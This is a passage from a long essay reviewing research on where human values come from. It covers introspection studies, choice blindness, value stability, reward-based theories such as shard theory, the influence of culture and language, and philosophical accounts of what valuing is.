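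The Americans can't all be more benevolent than people in general, but their mistake may be about others rather than themselves. Elster and colleagues cite research in which people judged the values of friends and family quite accurately but misjudged those of large groups. They also cite several studies that found little sign of people adjusting their reported values to make a good impression. Those studies count against deliberate faking, but not against Approval Reward, which would make people sincerely endorse what others admire.

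### How well people know their own reasons

A sincere answer can still be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for their reasons, they rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a judgement. In one study, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

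In another study, 152 students read an extract from a novel, and some got a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had added to the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Both groups were probably relying on the same idea of what makes a story moving, because only one of them had a reaction to the description to remember.

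Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also accept that people might do better if they knew in advance to watch their own thinking.

Newer evidence suggests that they do much better under those conditions. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, after being told to pay attention to how they chose. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86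 in the two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in the one with films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

Participants could have worked out their weights from their choices, as an outsider would. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other people and paid them for accurate guesses of the weights. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants knew something that the choices didn't reveal.

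These results can be reconciled with Nisbett and Wilson's. People may know roughly how much they care about the things they count as reasons, but miss other influences. Most people would accept the size of a home as a reason for renting it, but not a stocking's place on a table as a reason for calling it well made. Similarly, Ruth might report accurately how much her cousin's troubles mattered to her, without realising that she also felt kinder at the weekend because she had slept well. Even an accurate report would cover only the choices she had just made, and she might weigh things differently next month.

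### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would recognise their own moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

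The first page of the survey had a slip of paper lightly glued over part of it. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a second set of statements, some of which meant the opposite of the originals. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then had participants read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

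Participants corrected 47 per cent of the reversed answers, usually by saying that they must have misread the question, but 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of them. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and 53 per cent of participants made at least one argument that all three raters judged to support the opposite of their original answer.

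The people who missed a reversal were not indifferent to the statement. Their original ratings were far enough from the middle of the nine-point scale that the reversal shifted them by an average of 4.4 points. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed 31 per cent of reversals on statements they had rated 1 or 9. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no more likely to notice a reversal than anyone else.

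Hall and colleagues think this is awkward for theories such as Haidt's, in which moral judgements come from intuition. If people have a gut feeling about each statement, the reversed one ought to feel wrong. But most of these statements set two things people like against each other. A person who reads that welfare matters more than personal integrity may think of the sick and the poor and feel drawn to agree, then think of secret files and feel drawn to the opposite statement. In Byrnes's account, valence belongs to the thought a person is having, so both reactions could be real. Moral judgements could then still come from gut feelings, but people would often have no single stored verdict for those feelings to express.

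The setting also encouraged people to accept the answer as theirs. They saw it marked in their own hand, and the experimenter summed it up for them ("so you do agree that…?") before they explained it. Most people would trust a written record over their memory of one item among 12. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can find sincere-sounding arguments for either side than that their opinions changed.

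Opinions can change in this way, though. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in similar experiments have come, within seconds of a swap, to like the option they had rejected. People may not notice such a change. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students shifted their opinion after writing an essay against it. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students gave their new opinion. A person's impression of having always held a value is therefore weak evidence that they have.

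### Values with few reasons behind them

If people can argue for either side so easily, they may not have had many reasons for their original answer. Maio and Olson (1998) proposed in *Values as truisms* that values are often truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone around a person shares and rarely questions. Most people who agree that equality is important have never had to defend it. Maio and Olson predicted that if these people had to examine their reasons for a value, they would change their rating of its importance, because they would find few reasons and might be swayed by whatever came to mind.

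In the first experiment, people who analysed their reasons for particular values changed their ratings of those values. In the second, this happened only when the researchers had not given them supporting arguments, so it is unlikely that thinking about a value is enough by itself to change how people rate it.

It is less obvious which rating better represents the person. In a third experiment, Maio and Olson found that ratings made after analysing reasons predicted people's attitudes on related issues less well, but only among high self-monitors, who adjust how they present themselves to suit the situation. A few minutes of reflection seems to have given these people an answer less connected to their other views. If Ruth had spent the week listing reasons for second chances, she might have ended it with a new value that was no better considered than her old one.

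### Signs of something lasting

People's reports of their values partly agree over time, which they would not do if people made up their answers from nothing. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) measured 20 values in 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. Participants repeatedly picked the most and least important values from sets of five, so they could not rate everything highly. The average correlation between the first and second scores was 0.55, compared with 0.75 for personality traits such as sociability.

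Most values were steadier among people who cared about them more. For power over resources, the correlation was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. Averaged across all the values, the correlation at the 80th percentile was 0.77, about the same as for traits. Benevolence and security did not become clearly steadier with importance. Lake and colleagues suggest that people are under pressure to uphold these two values whether or not they personally care about them.

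The sample may make values look steadier than they are. Fewer than four in ten of the 7,453 people who began the study were still taking part two years later. Those who stayed were older and cared more about security and less about stimulation, so their lives and views may also change little.

Most studies that track the same adults' values cover three years or less, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German panels, one of peace activists and one representative of the population, which ran for 18 and 26 years. They found that values keep developing throughout adulthood, but more slowly than in youth.

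Other people's ratings provide a separate check, because a friend who describes Ruth doesn't share her mood on the day she fills in the form. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) found a median correlation of 0.47 between people's reports of their broad values and the reports of others who knew them well, compared with 0.51 for personality traits. After a correction for measurement error, both were above 0.65. So the questionnaire measures something that other people can also detect. That may not be the reflective value, because Ruth's friends have heard her talk about fairness for years and could predict her answer even if she had only ever said it out of habit.

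### The brain-imaging evidence

In *Generating value(s)*, Brosch, Coppin and colleagues (2011) looked for a link between people's reported values and their brains' response to reward. If people who say they value self-interest also respond more strongly to money, the reported value and the immediate reaction might have a common origin.

Nineteen people lay in a scanner and accepted or refused offers that divided money between themselves and a charity they had chosen. Some offers gave them a point, worth about 60 cents, while others cost them a point and gave the charity two. People who put more weight on self-interest in Schwartz's questionnaire accepted fewer of the costly donations (r = −0.51). Their ventral striatum, the region that tracked prediction errors in Lockwood and colleagues' shock experiment, also responded more strongly to their own gains. In a second task, with usable data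 from 17 of the participants, those who valued openness to change had a stronger dorsal striatum response when they held back a habitual key press.

Brosch and colleagues suggest that a strong response to one's own gains could reinforce selfish choices until they become a set of values. Such a process would be good evidence for a shared origin, but the study is too small to establish it. With only 19 people, the correlation of −0.51 between values and donations has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.78 to −0.07, so the link could be very strong or close to zero.

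The brain results are even less certain. The researchers tested many points within a few regions they had chosen in advance, using a threshold of one in a thousand at each point without correcting for the number of points tested. In a sample of 19, a correlation has to be about 0.66 to pass that threshold. A moderate correlation would usually go undetected, and one that did pass would probably look stronger than it was.

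Participants also filled in the questionnaire after they left the scanner. Someone who had just turned down a series of chances to help the Red Cross might have rated self-interest higher as a result. The correlation would then show that people based their reports on their recent behaviour, the opposite of what it seems to show. A larger study could avoid this by measuring values weeks before the scan.

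Giving to charity did not produce a reward response in this study, which doesn't fit a simple reward account of values. People who gave more showed less activity in the striatum during costly offers, and more in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in thinking about other people's needs. Earlier studies had found that giving can be rewarding, and Brosch and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been poorly suited to eliciting this response. They also suggest that altruism may depend on a different mechanism and not share a common currency with selfish rewards. The small sample limits this finding as much as the others.

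### When reports and indirect measures disagree

Researchers can also measure attitudes without asking about them, for example from bodily responses, behaviour or reaction times. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures into categories, and the researcher infers an attitude from how quickly they do it. The results often differ from what people report. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of research on how well people know themselves, treats such gaps as evidence that people lack full access to their own mental processes, even when they have no motive to hide anything from themselves.

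Nisbett and Wilson found little agreement between what people reported and how they behaved in the older experiments they reviewed. In one, people agreed to repeat a task that involved electric shocks. Those given a poor reason for repeating it learned faster the second time and showed a weaker skin response to the shocks than those given a good reason, as if the shocks hurt them less. But they didn't report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson asked the researchers behind such studies for the correlations between participants' reports and behavior. Three still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero.

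More recent results are less uniform. The weights that Morris and colleagues inferred from people's choices, also an indirect measure, agreed well with the reports. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, developed a dictionary of Chinese words associated with each of Schwartz's values and counted how often 230 people used them in writing. The counts correlated with the same people's questionnaire answers. Counting words avoids some of the problems of self-report, although people also choose their words with readers in mind.

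How well two measures agree probably depends on whether they concern the same thing. Morris and colleagues compared the weight people said they gave to kitchen quality with the weight they had given it in choices minutes earlier. A skin response to a shock and a judgement of how much it hurt are less closely matched, and a reaction time and a considered opinion are even less so. A gap between two measures therefore doesn't show that either is wrong. Any good indirect test of Ruth's reaction to the word "hostel" would have disagreed with her answer to the student, because she did recoil at the word and also came to believe in second chances.

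### Steady for years, movable in minutes

The evidence for stability and the evidence for construction conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that a person's score is the sum of a lasting part and a momentary part, which includes mood, recent events and careless answers. If the lasting part stays the same for two years and the momentary parts are unrelated, the correlation between the two scores is the lasting part's share of the variation:

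r = L / (L + M)

L is the variation between people in the lasting part, and M is the variation in the momentary part. With Lake and colleagues' average of 0.55, 55 per cent of the variation is lasting and 45 per cent is momentary, which leaves plenty for an experimenter to influence. Some influences wouldn't show up in a correlation. If listing reasons lowered everybody's rating of equality by one point, the old and new ratings would still correlate perfectly, because the differences between people would stay the same.

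We can't tell from this arithmetic what lasts in Ruth's mind. She may have stored a verdict, such as "fairness matters a great deal". Or she may have stored only separate considerations, such as her cousin's story and her fear of break-ins, and form a new verdict each time from the ones that come to mind. Even then, she would give similar answers as long as her memories and surroundings stayed much the same. Lake and colleagues cite studies in which people's values changed after they emigrated or went through other major events. These changes are easy to explain if people rebuild their answers from what is around them, but such events could also change a stored verdict.

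The second possibility can explain several of the findings together. If Ruth has ten considerations about fairness and answers according to the majority of three that come to mind at random, she will always favour fairness when nine of the ten support it, but only two times in three when six do. People who give a value high importance probably have considerations that mostly point the same way, so they should give steadier answers, as Lake and colleagues found for most values. They should also be quicker to notice a reversed answer, as Hall and colleagues found. For someone with mixed considerations, reading a reversed statement brings the other side to mind, and the arguments they then give are sincere.

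This is only a sketch, and it doesn't explain why benevolence and security don't become steadier as they become more important to people. But researchers could test it by measuring people's values several times over a few years and then giving them a survey with reversed answers. The people whose answers had varied most should miss the most reversals, even after accounting for how extreme their original ratings were.

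The sketch fits Byrnes's view that judging a question takes a series of snap assessments, because each consideration needs only its own valence. Byrnes's theory would then have to predict both which considerations a person has and how the person feels about each. Past reward could explain Ruth's fear of break-ins and her sympathy for her cousin. It is harder to see how it explains Maio and Olson's second experiment, in which people held on to their values because someone had just given them arguments.

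## Whether language, culture and reasoning are a second source of values

The arguments that kept people's values steady in Maio and Olson's experiment reached them through language. Ruth also got much of her knowledge of prisons, and the phrase "second chances", through language. Perhaps words change what people value only by drawing on what they have already learned from reward. Or perhaps people pick up values along with a language and a culture, much as they pick up grammar, and reward plays a smaller part.

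### Values grown from reward

In shard theory, Pope and Turner try to explain values with reward alone. They start from a limit on what genes can do. Genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening, because a child's brain learns the concept of death from experience and nobody can predict which neurons will represent it. Genes can build cruder circuits, such as one that sends a reward when a hungry child has sugar on the tongue. Pope and Turner also assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, which gives it a model of the world.

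Suppose a baby happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and takes a sip. The reward strengthens a simple rule: if a juice pouch is in front of me, reach for it. The baby still does nothing about juice behind it. Later, when it has a rough model of the room, it may happen to turn round, see the pouch and drink. That reward strengthens turning round as well. As such rules accumulate, they start to draw on the baby's model of the world and a basic ability to plan. Pope and Turner call this collection of rules a juice shard. They say shards "bid" for plans, meaning that each one makes some plans more likely and others less.

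The juice shard favours plans that lead to juice rather than reward. When the reward came, the baby's brain was representing a pouch and not its own reward circuit, so the reward strengthened thoughts about the pouch. An adult with this shard would refuse a brain wire that stimulated the sugar circuit directly, because they would expect to drink less juice. The theory can therefore explain how reward produces people who care about things other than reward, though Pope and Turner allow that some people also come to value pleasure for its own sake.

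Shards have the most influence in situations like the ones in which they formed. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner argue that this is because the rewards for helping children, such as a smile, mostly come face to face. Ruth might feel more for one former prisoner at her door than for a hostel full of them described in a letter.

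On this theory, reflective values come from the same shards as immediate reactions. When people avoid the sweets aisle because they foresee how seeing sweets will affect them, shards that can plan ahead are keeping the sweets shard from becoming fully active. A person can also have a strong doughnut shard and want to be rid of it, if the shards that influence their thinking about themselves favour a future without it. The theory also explains why nobody manages to write down all their values. "Maximise joy" sounds right until someone describes a case that activates a shard concerned with something else, which is how counterexamples work in moral philosophy.

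Pope and Turner acknowledge that they have left out people who revise their moral views by reflection, without any new reward from outside, and people who absorb values from their culture. A second source of values would show up in these cases. When a reader asked how crude rewards could produce jealousy at seeing a partner dance with someone else, Turner replied "I don't know", but guessed that culture might put the idea into a person's head and reward might then turn it into a shard. If so, reward determines which ideas gain force, but some of the ideas come from culture.

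### Goals chosen on purpose

In a critical essay on shard theory, a recent cognitive science graduate argues that the theory covers only one kind of learning, conditioning. A bright colour or a previously rewarding object can capture our attention, but we can also direct it deliberately, as when we decide to concentrate on a lecture. The graduate suggests that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them. A commenter who had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience agreed, and added that people choose explicit goals through a distinct process. The commenter also doubted that people would always care about juice rather than reward, because anyone able to work out what drives their own reward could start to pursue it.

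Defenders can reply that explicit goals also come from reward. The essay's author accepted that a system trained on reward might develop general goals that then direct everything else. The shopper who avoids the sweets aisle already has top-down control of this kind. So a goal's control over someone's urges is not evidence that the goal came from another source. But the reply gives no rule for when a goal overrides an urge, and the difficulty of dieting shows that it doesn't always do so.

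Pope has since described values more broadly. Pope says on the podcast AXRP that people's values affect which plans come to mind as well as how they rank them. Someone who wants their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her to safety, not of an explosion that throws her body into the street, though that would also get her out. Pope adds that the parts of our planning we call "values" are mostly those that other people encourage and that we endorse when we examine ourselves. A programmer would happily take a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but would not want to stop being a good person.

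In the same interview, Pope says that most human thinking comes from learning to predict, and that a smaller amount of reward learning points it in useful directions. Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, starts from nearly the same picture of the brain and concludes that the values people profess come mainly from learning to predict.

### Values learned from talk

In Millidge's account, a child first learns about values as a language model does, by predicting what people will say and do. People often talk about right and wrong, judge each other by these ideas, and teach them to their children, so concepts such as "fair" and "selfish" become prominent in the child's model of the world. At this stage, the child can predict what people will call fair without necessarily caring about fairness.

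The concepts then acquire valence. Words such as "good" already have positive valence, and praise often follows good behaviour. The brain also generalises from one concept to similar ones. To see how this could work, suppose the brain represents each concept by two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and estimates its value as a weighted sum:

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the weights are 10 and 0, "freedom" is (1, 0), and "low taxes" is (0, 1). Then "freedom" has a value of 10 and "low taxes" has a value of 0. Suppose a listener then hears hundreds of speeches that mention the two together. To predict the speeches better, the listener's brain makes the concepts more alike, and "low taxes" moves to (0.6, 0.8). Its value rises to 6, even though the weights the brain learned from reward haven't changed and the listener has gained nothing from low taxes. Millidge thinks that much propaganda works this way, and that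 this is why people who agree on one political question often agree on logically unrelated ones.

Millidge argues that such concepts have so much influence because innate drives leave people a lot of freedom. Food, water and shelter are strongly rewarding, but once people have them, reward gives little guidance about how to spend an evening or vote on a hostel. People then ask what they should do rather than what they need to do, and they find the answer in their culture.

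A person acts on that answer by using the concept as a prompt. Millidge compares the prefrontal cortex to a controller that has learned to get useful output from a language model. Ruth can ask herself what a fair neighbour would do, and her model of the world will supply a plan, even though she has never been rewarded for anything like it. The cortex also sends signals back to the regions that release dopamine, which is why a photograph of a snake frightens us less than a snake does. Millidge proposes that, through these signals, a concept such as fairness can produce something like its own reward, which trains habits of thought that fit the concept.

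This account explains how a conversation or a book can change someone's values, since new information rearranges the concepts. It also explains why people act against the values they profess, because habits trained by basic rewards can still override those values. But the prompting step alone doesn't explain why a person acts on one plan rather than another. Ruth could also ask herself what a ruthless landlord would do, and she would get a workable plan. She chooses between the plans because she cares about being fair, and Millidge's own explanation of why she cares relies on praise and on the valence that words like "good" already have.

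Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, shares Millidge's aim of working out how the brain implements values but thinks the account makes innate drives too weak. Evolution had to give people drives beyond hunger and thirst, such as a drive for social status, which remains active in people who are well fed and safe. Kulveit also says that many evolutionarily older processes run "on the body" and supply important reward signals to the parts of the brain that learn later. On this view, reward signals never become weak enough for culture alone to determine a decision. Kulveit also doubts that the brain's model of the world is neutral, since reward influences what the brain learns about.

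Millidge agreed that status is rewarding in itself and the drive for it affects which values spread through a society. But people get status by living up to whatever those around them value, so the same drive can produce a monk in one place and a banker in another. This is a good reply about status, but it does not address the signals from the body. A tired or frightened person may judge the hostel differently whatever their culture has taught them.

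Kulveit also worried that the values people put into words may be the ones that spread well rather than the ones that suit the people who hold them. For example, someone who cares about others may learn from a movement that the best way to care is to recruit for the movement. Millidge agreed that this happens, but replied that any goal from outside has to draw on a motive the person already has.

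That answer brings the two sides closer together. If an outside goal always needs an existing motive, then culture supplies much of what people value, and innate drives supply much of the motivation to pursue it. This also fills a gap in Byrnes's account, since Approval Reward could make Ruth want to be admired but couldn't determine what she wanted to be admired for. Culture is then a second source of what Ruth values, though it may not be a source of her motivation to act on it.

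### Meat or dairy

A person's past can also influence their choices through the questions they ask themselves. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, sincerely kept its laws and later became an atheist. She now rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, in her feelings as well as in what she says. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still thinks of days as starting at sunset.

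The question can change what she eats. Suppose she would enjoy four possible lunches by these amounts:

| | Spicy | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 9 | 1 |
| Dairy | 7 | 6 |

If she asks "meat or dairy?" and judges each group by its average, she chooses dairy (6.5 to 5) and then the spicy dairy dish, worth 7. If she asks "spicy or mild?" instead, she chooses spicy (8 to 3.5) and then the spicy meat dish, worth 9. Her tastes are the same in both cases, so a theory based only on how rewarding she finds each lunch would not explain the difference.

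Aronowitz calls such a division of options and situations a state space. A reinforcement learner can assign values only to the options and situations it distinguishes, so its state space limits what it can learn to prefer. One could reply that people choose their divisions to suit their goals, in which case the divisions add nothing. That would be true of a robot whose designer picks the best map for its job. The value of a map is the usefulness of the best plan the robot can make with it, minus the cost of computing with it:

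value of map = usefulness of best plan − cost of computing

Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a hedge maze. A detailed three-dimensional map might allow a plan worth 100 points, minus 30 for using the map, while a simple floor plan might allow one worth 95, minus 5. The floor plan is better, with a net value of 90 rather than 70. A robot that trims the hedges would also need to know their height. An observer could infer a good deal about each robot's job from its map, but only because the designer chose the map with that job in mind.

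The way people divide up events and options also has other causes. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German often does not, and French speakers were more likely to mark a new event at that point. Masha's way of dividing up her options comes from values she no longer holds. Aronowitz concludes that the way people divide up their options is part of what they value, so Masha is ambivalent and not simply slow to update.

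The argument applies only to agents with limited computing power. An agent without limits would compare all four lunches directly and choose the spicy meat, whatever question it started with. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of ideal choice, the value of an option stays the same however finely one divides it. An unlimited agent could also redraw its categories without effort whenever its values changed, so the categories would never preserve an old value. People who redraw their categories have to translate years of memories into new terms, and that effort is wasted if their values change back.

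Aronowitz's conclusion seems too strong in one respect. A cook with no religious beliefs who has worked for years in a kosher restaurant might also ask "meat or dairy?" at home, but it would be odd to say the cook partly values Jewish law. A division can show that someone's surroundings once made a distinction important without showing that the person cares about it. Aronowitz could answer that what matters is whether the division systematically favours something. In another of the paper's examples, Zaid picks up his brother's way of planning around birds. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about them, but admits that this may not be intuitive.

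The case is also weaker evidence against shard theory than against the idea that values are simply current rewards. Praise and reproof in childhood could have taught Masha to separate meat from dairy, and Pope already counts the plans that come to mind as part of a person's values. The French and German speakers are harder for a reward theory to explain, because they seem to have learned how to divide events just by learning to speak. But most people don't value where an event begins.

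### How a means can become an end

*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) gives a formal account of how innate rewards could lead to values as different as conquest and holiness. Basic values are experiences that are good or bad by nature, such as food, pain or admiration. Contextual values are things that lead to basic values in particular situations, while ultimate values are general rules or goals, such as "conquer land" or "do not lie", that do so across many situations.

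Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, who might have devoted his life to conquest, philosophy or luxury. Each recommends a different action in each place, and each action has some probability of leading to a basic reward:

| Ultimate value | On the battlefield | At the palace | In the public square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Charge: 0.9 | Rally the nobles: 0.4 | Parade: 0.9 |
| Philosophy | Flee: 0.2 | Talk with philosophers: 0.4 | Talk with philosophers: 0.5 |
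| Luxury | Flee: 0.2 | Drink: 0.6 | Court women: 0.3 |

If Alexander expects to spend equal time in each place, conquest averages about 0.73 and the other two about 0.37 each. He therefore adopts conquest and from then on pursues it everywhere, even at the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. Rigoli suggests that the brain works this way because following one good rule is easier than calculating afresh in every situation. People are not normally aware of the calculation. Someone like Alexander simply wants to conquer, and may keep wanting to after conquest has become ruinous.

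The model can also represent temptation. If the sight of wine makes Alexander think only of the palace and ignore the other places, luxury beats conquest by 0.6 to 0.4. Rigoli also separates how hard people pursue a value from how they feel while pursuing it. Vigour depends on how much better the chosen value seems than the alternatives, and mood depends on how much basic reward it brings. A believer who thinks life is for suffering may therefore be miserable but still energetic, because every alternative seems to end in hell.

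Innate rewards determine which ultimate values people adopt in this theory, but they may not be the only source of those values. Alexander chose from a list of three, and the model explains how he chose but not how philosophy came to be one of the options. Rigoli expects communication with other people to be essential for that. Someone who has never heard of a life of philosophy can't compare it with conquest. Culture can also change the probabilities, since parading is rewarding only where crowds admire conquerors.

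### Goals taken from other people

In a later paper, *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) asks whether learning can change what counts as rewarding. Many models of choice start from a given reward function, which defines how desirable each outcome is. Rigoli argues that people and animals add to this function during their lives, so that they come to value for their own sake things that were once only means to something else.

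The best evidence comes from an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, so the sugar water lost its appeal. When the rats could press a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it anyway. They seem to have wanted the cue for itself, since they no longer wanted the sugar water.

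In a related experiment, rats learned that a cue predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the cue. After the experimenters made the food unappealing, the rats stopped responding to the cue but continued to respond to the tone. So a signal's value may depend less on the original reward when more steps separate the two. Rigoli notes, however, that researchers have not yet tested whether devaluing the food would stop rats working to hear the tone.

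Learning to respond to a tone is much simpler than coming to value something as abstract as "second chances". Rigoli suggests that people might get from one to the other by generalising. Someone who has won approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents may infer that all three are cases of respecting tradition, and then pursue tradition in new situations. Rigoli calls this speculative. If it is right, people could reason their way to a value they had not learned from any single reward, although the examples they reasoned from would still depend on rewards.

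Rigoli also proposes a source of values that doesn't begin with reward, called imitative incentive learning, in which people infer what someone else is pursuing and adopt it as their own goal. In one study, children aged three to five received plastic discs for correct answers on a task, but the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to get them. Afterwards, receiving discs did improve the observers' performance, though nobody had ever exchanged a disc for anything.

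Rigoli considers this type of study the most compelling evidence for such learning. It rules out the simplest alternative, that the children had learned what the discs could buy. But they may have wanted what other children had. That could be an innate social motive, and the discs would then still be a means of satisfying it. Rigoli also doubts that verbal instruction is a separate route. Telling someone to value something might work by linking it with approval, or by revealing what the speaker wants.

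If people do adopt goals by watching others, it becomes hard to say whether values have one source or two. A person could copy a goal from a neighbour without any reward, and the goal could become part of their reward function. They would then learn from it in the ordinary way, because some results would feel like successes and others like failures. The tendency to copy goals is itself innate, so a defender of the one-source view could still count this as one source. But that view would no longer mean that innate rewards determine what people come to value.

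### Three accounts of valuing

So far "value" has meant anything from a desire for juice to a principle that guides a whole life. Philosophers give different accounts of what makes something a value and not just a strong desire, so the standard a reward learner must meet depends on the account.

In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt argued that what distinguishes a person is wanting to want some things and not others. He described an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. A "wanton", by contrast, has desires but doesn't care which of them leads to action.

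A reward learner could have desires about its own desires if it could represent them. In shard theory, some shards favour keeping or losing others. In Byrnes's theory, the thought "I am someone who smokes" has a valence of its own. Both come close to Frankfurt's description and share a problem with it that Gary Watson raised in 1975. A desire about a desire is still a desire, so if a smoker wants to smoke and also wants not to want to, it isn't obvious why the second desire should represent the smoker any more than the craving does.

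Watson instead separated valuing from desiring. To value something is to judge it good, and people can desire things they don't judge good at all. One of Watson's examples is a squash player who, while suffering a humiliating defeat, wants to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet. The player doesn't think that doing so would be even slightly good. Watson followed Plato in holding that reason is a source of motivation, so this account fits best with the idea of a second source of values.

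It is also the hardest for a reward learner to satisfy. A learned value estimates future reward, but a person can always ask whether what reward has taught them to like is really good. On Millidge's account, the brain could learn to predict what people call good separately from learning what is rewarding. This seems to help, but predicting that people will call something good is different from judging that it is good. Someone who says "everybody here approves of this, and it's wrong" has correctly predicted what other people call good but disagrees with them.

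On Michael Bratman's account, to value something is to have a settled policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. Valuing something therefore differs from merely judging it good. Ruth may judge both a tidy street and second chances good, but have a policy of counting only second chances as a reason when the council asks about housing. A policy also connects decisions over time, which an isolated desire or judgement need not do.

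In the running-total models of choice, such a policy would fix the weight of one attribute across many decisions. This would let Ruth's conclusion last beyond the weekend, which those models lacked a way to do. A reward learner with memory could implement such a policy. Alexander's commitment to conquest is much like one, since he adopts it once and applies it everywhere. But Rigoli's selection happens outside awareness and favours whatever brings the most basic reward, while Ruth can reconsider her policy because someone has given her a good argument. To match Bratman's account fully, a learner would need to respond to the argument itself and not only to the pleasure of agreeing with the person who made it.

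### Telling one source from two

Some obvious tests would not settle whether values have a second source. If Ruth still values second chances after everyone who admired her for it has moved away, that would not show that approval never mattered. A value learned entirely from reward can outlast the reward, just as the rats kept working for a cue after its reward had lost its appeal. Differences between cultures would not settle the question either, because people in different cultures also receive praise for different things.

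Varying the order in which people hear two ideas would be more informative. In temporal-difference learning, value passes back from a later event to an earlier one, so speeches that always mention low taxes just before freedom should make low taxes more appealing. Speeches that mention freedom first should do so much less. If valence instead spreads because the brain represents the two concepts as more alike, as in Millidge's account, either order should make low taxes more appealing. Experimenters would have to keep listeners busy between pairs so that they didn't go back over the ideas in their own order.

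Another experiment could teach people an unfamiliar value through reading alone, such as a fictional country's custom of never selling a gift. One group could read about an admirable character who follows the custom, another about a dislikeable character who does, and a third could read texts that mention the custom alongside words like "honour" without describing anyone who follows it. Weeks later, in private, all three groups would have a chance to sell a gift for real money. If people acquire the value through approval, only the admirable character should have much effect. If people copy goals, the dislikeable character might have some effect too. If associations between words are enough, the third group should also turn down money.

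The results of interfering with the brain directly would be harder to interpret. A drug that weakened dopamine signals while people read could disrupt language learning as well as reward learning, since dopamine, as Rigoli notes, also plays a part in learning which events predict others.

Masha's case suggests a test without persuasion. One group could spend a month choosing windows, paint and garden plants from a catalogue sorted by how safe each item is for birds, though its labels never mention birds. Another group would use an ordinary catalogue. Afterwards, both groups could choose between two charities, one of them for birds. If the first group gave no more to the bird charity than the second, the sorting would have taught them a habit without changing what they cared about. If they gave more, the way they had divided up their options would have begun to change what they valued, without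 anyone praising their choices or giving them a reason to care about birds.

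## How reported values change behaviour, and how behaviour changes values

Ruth may have signed the petition because a neighbour was standing in front of her with a pen, so her signature is weak evidence of whether her belief in second chances affects her behaviour. Across many people and occasions, reported values correlate with behaviour, but the strength of the correlation seems to depend on who describes the behaviour.

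### How well reported values predict behaviour

*Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) compared Schwartz's ten values with common behaviours that express them. The relation was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide some of the effect of values. For example, almost everyone feels obliged to help a friend who asks, so even people who care little about benevolence do it. There is no such pressure to go parachuting, so whether people do it depends more on how much they value excitement.

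Some of their data on behaviour came from partners and peers, but most research in this area relies on people's descriptions of themselves. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) point out in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* that a statement such as "I try to help others" partly describes one's own character. If it correlates with a reported value, that may only show that two parts of a person's self-image agree. When earlier researchers asked about specific moral acts, the correlations with general moral values were no higher than 0.2 to 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so general values accounted for at most 4 to 9 per cent of the differences in behaviour.

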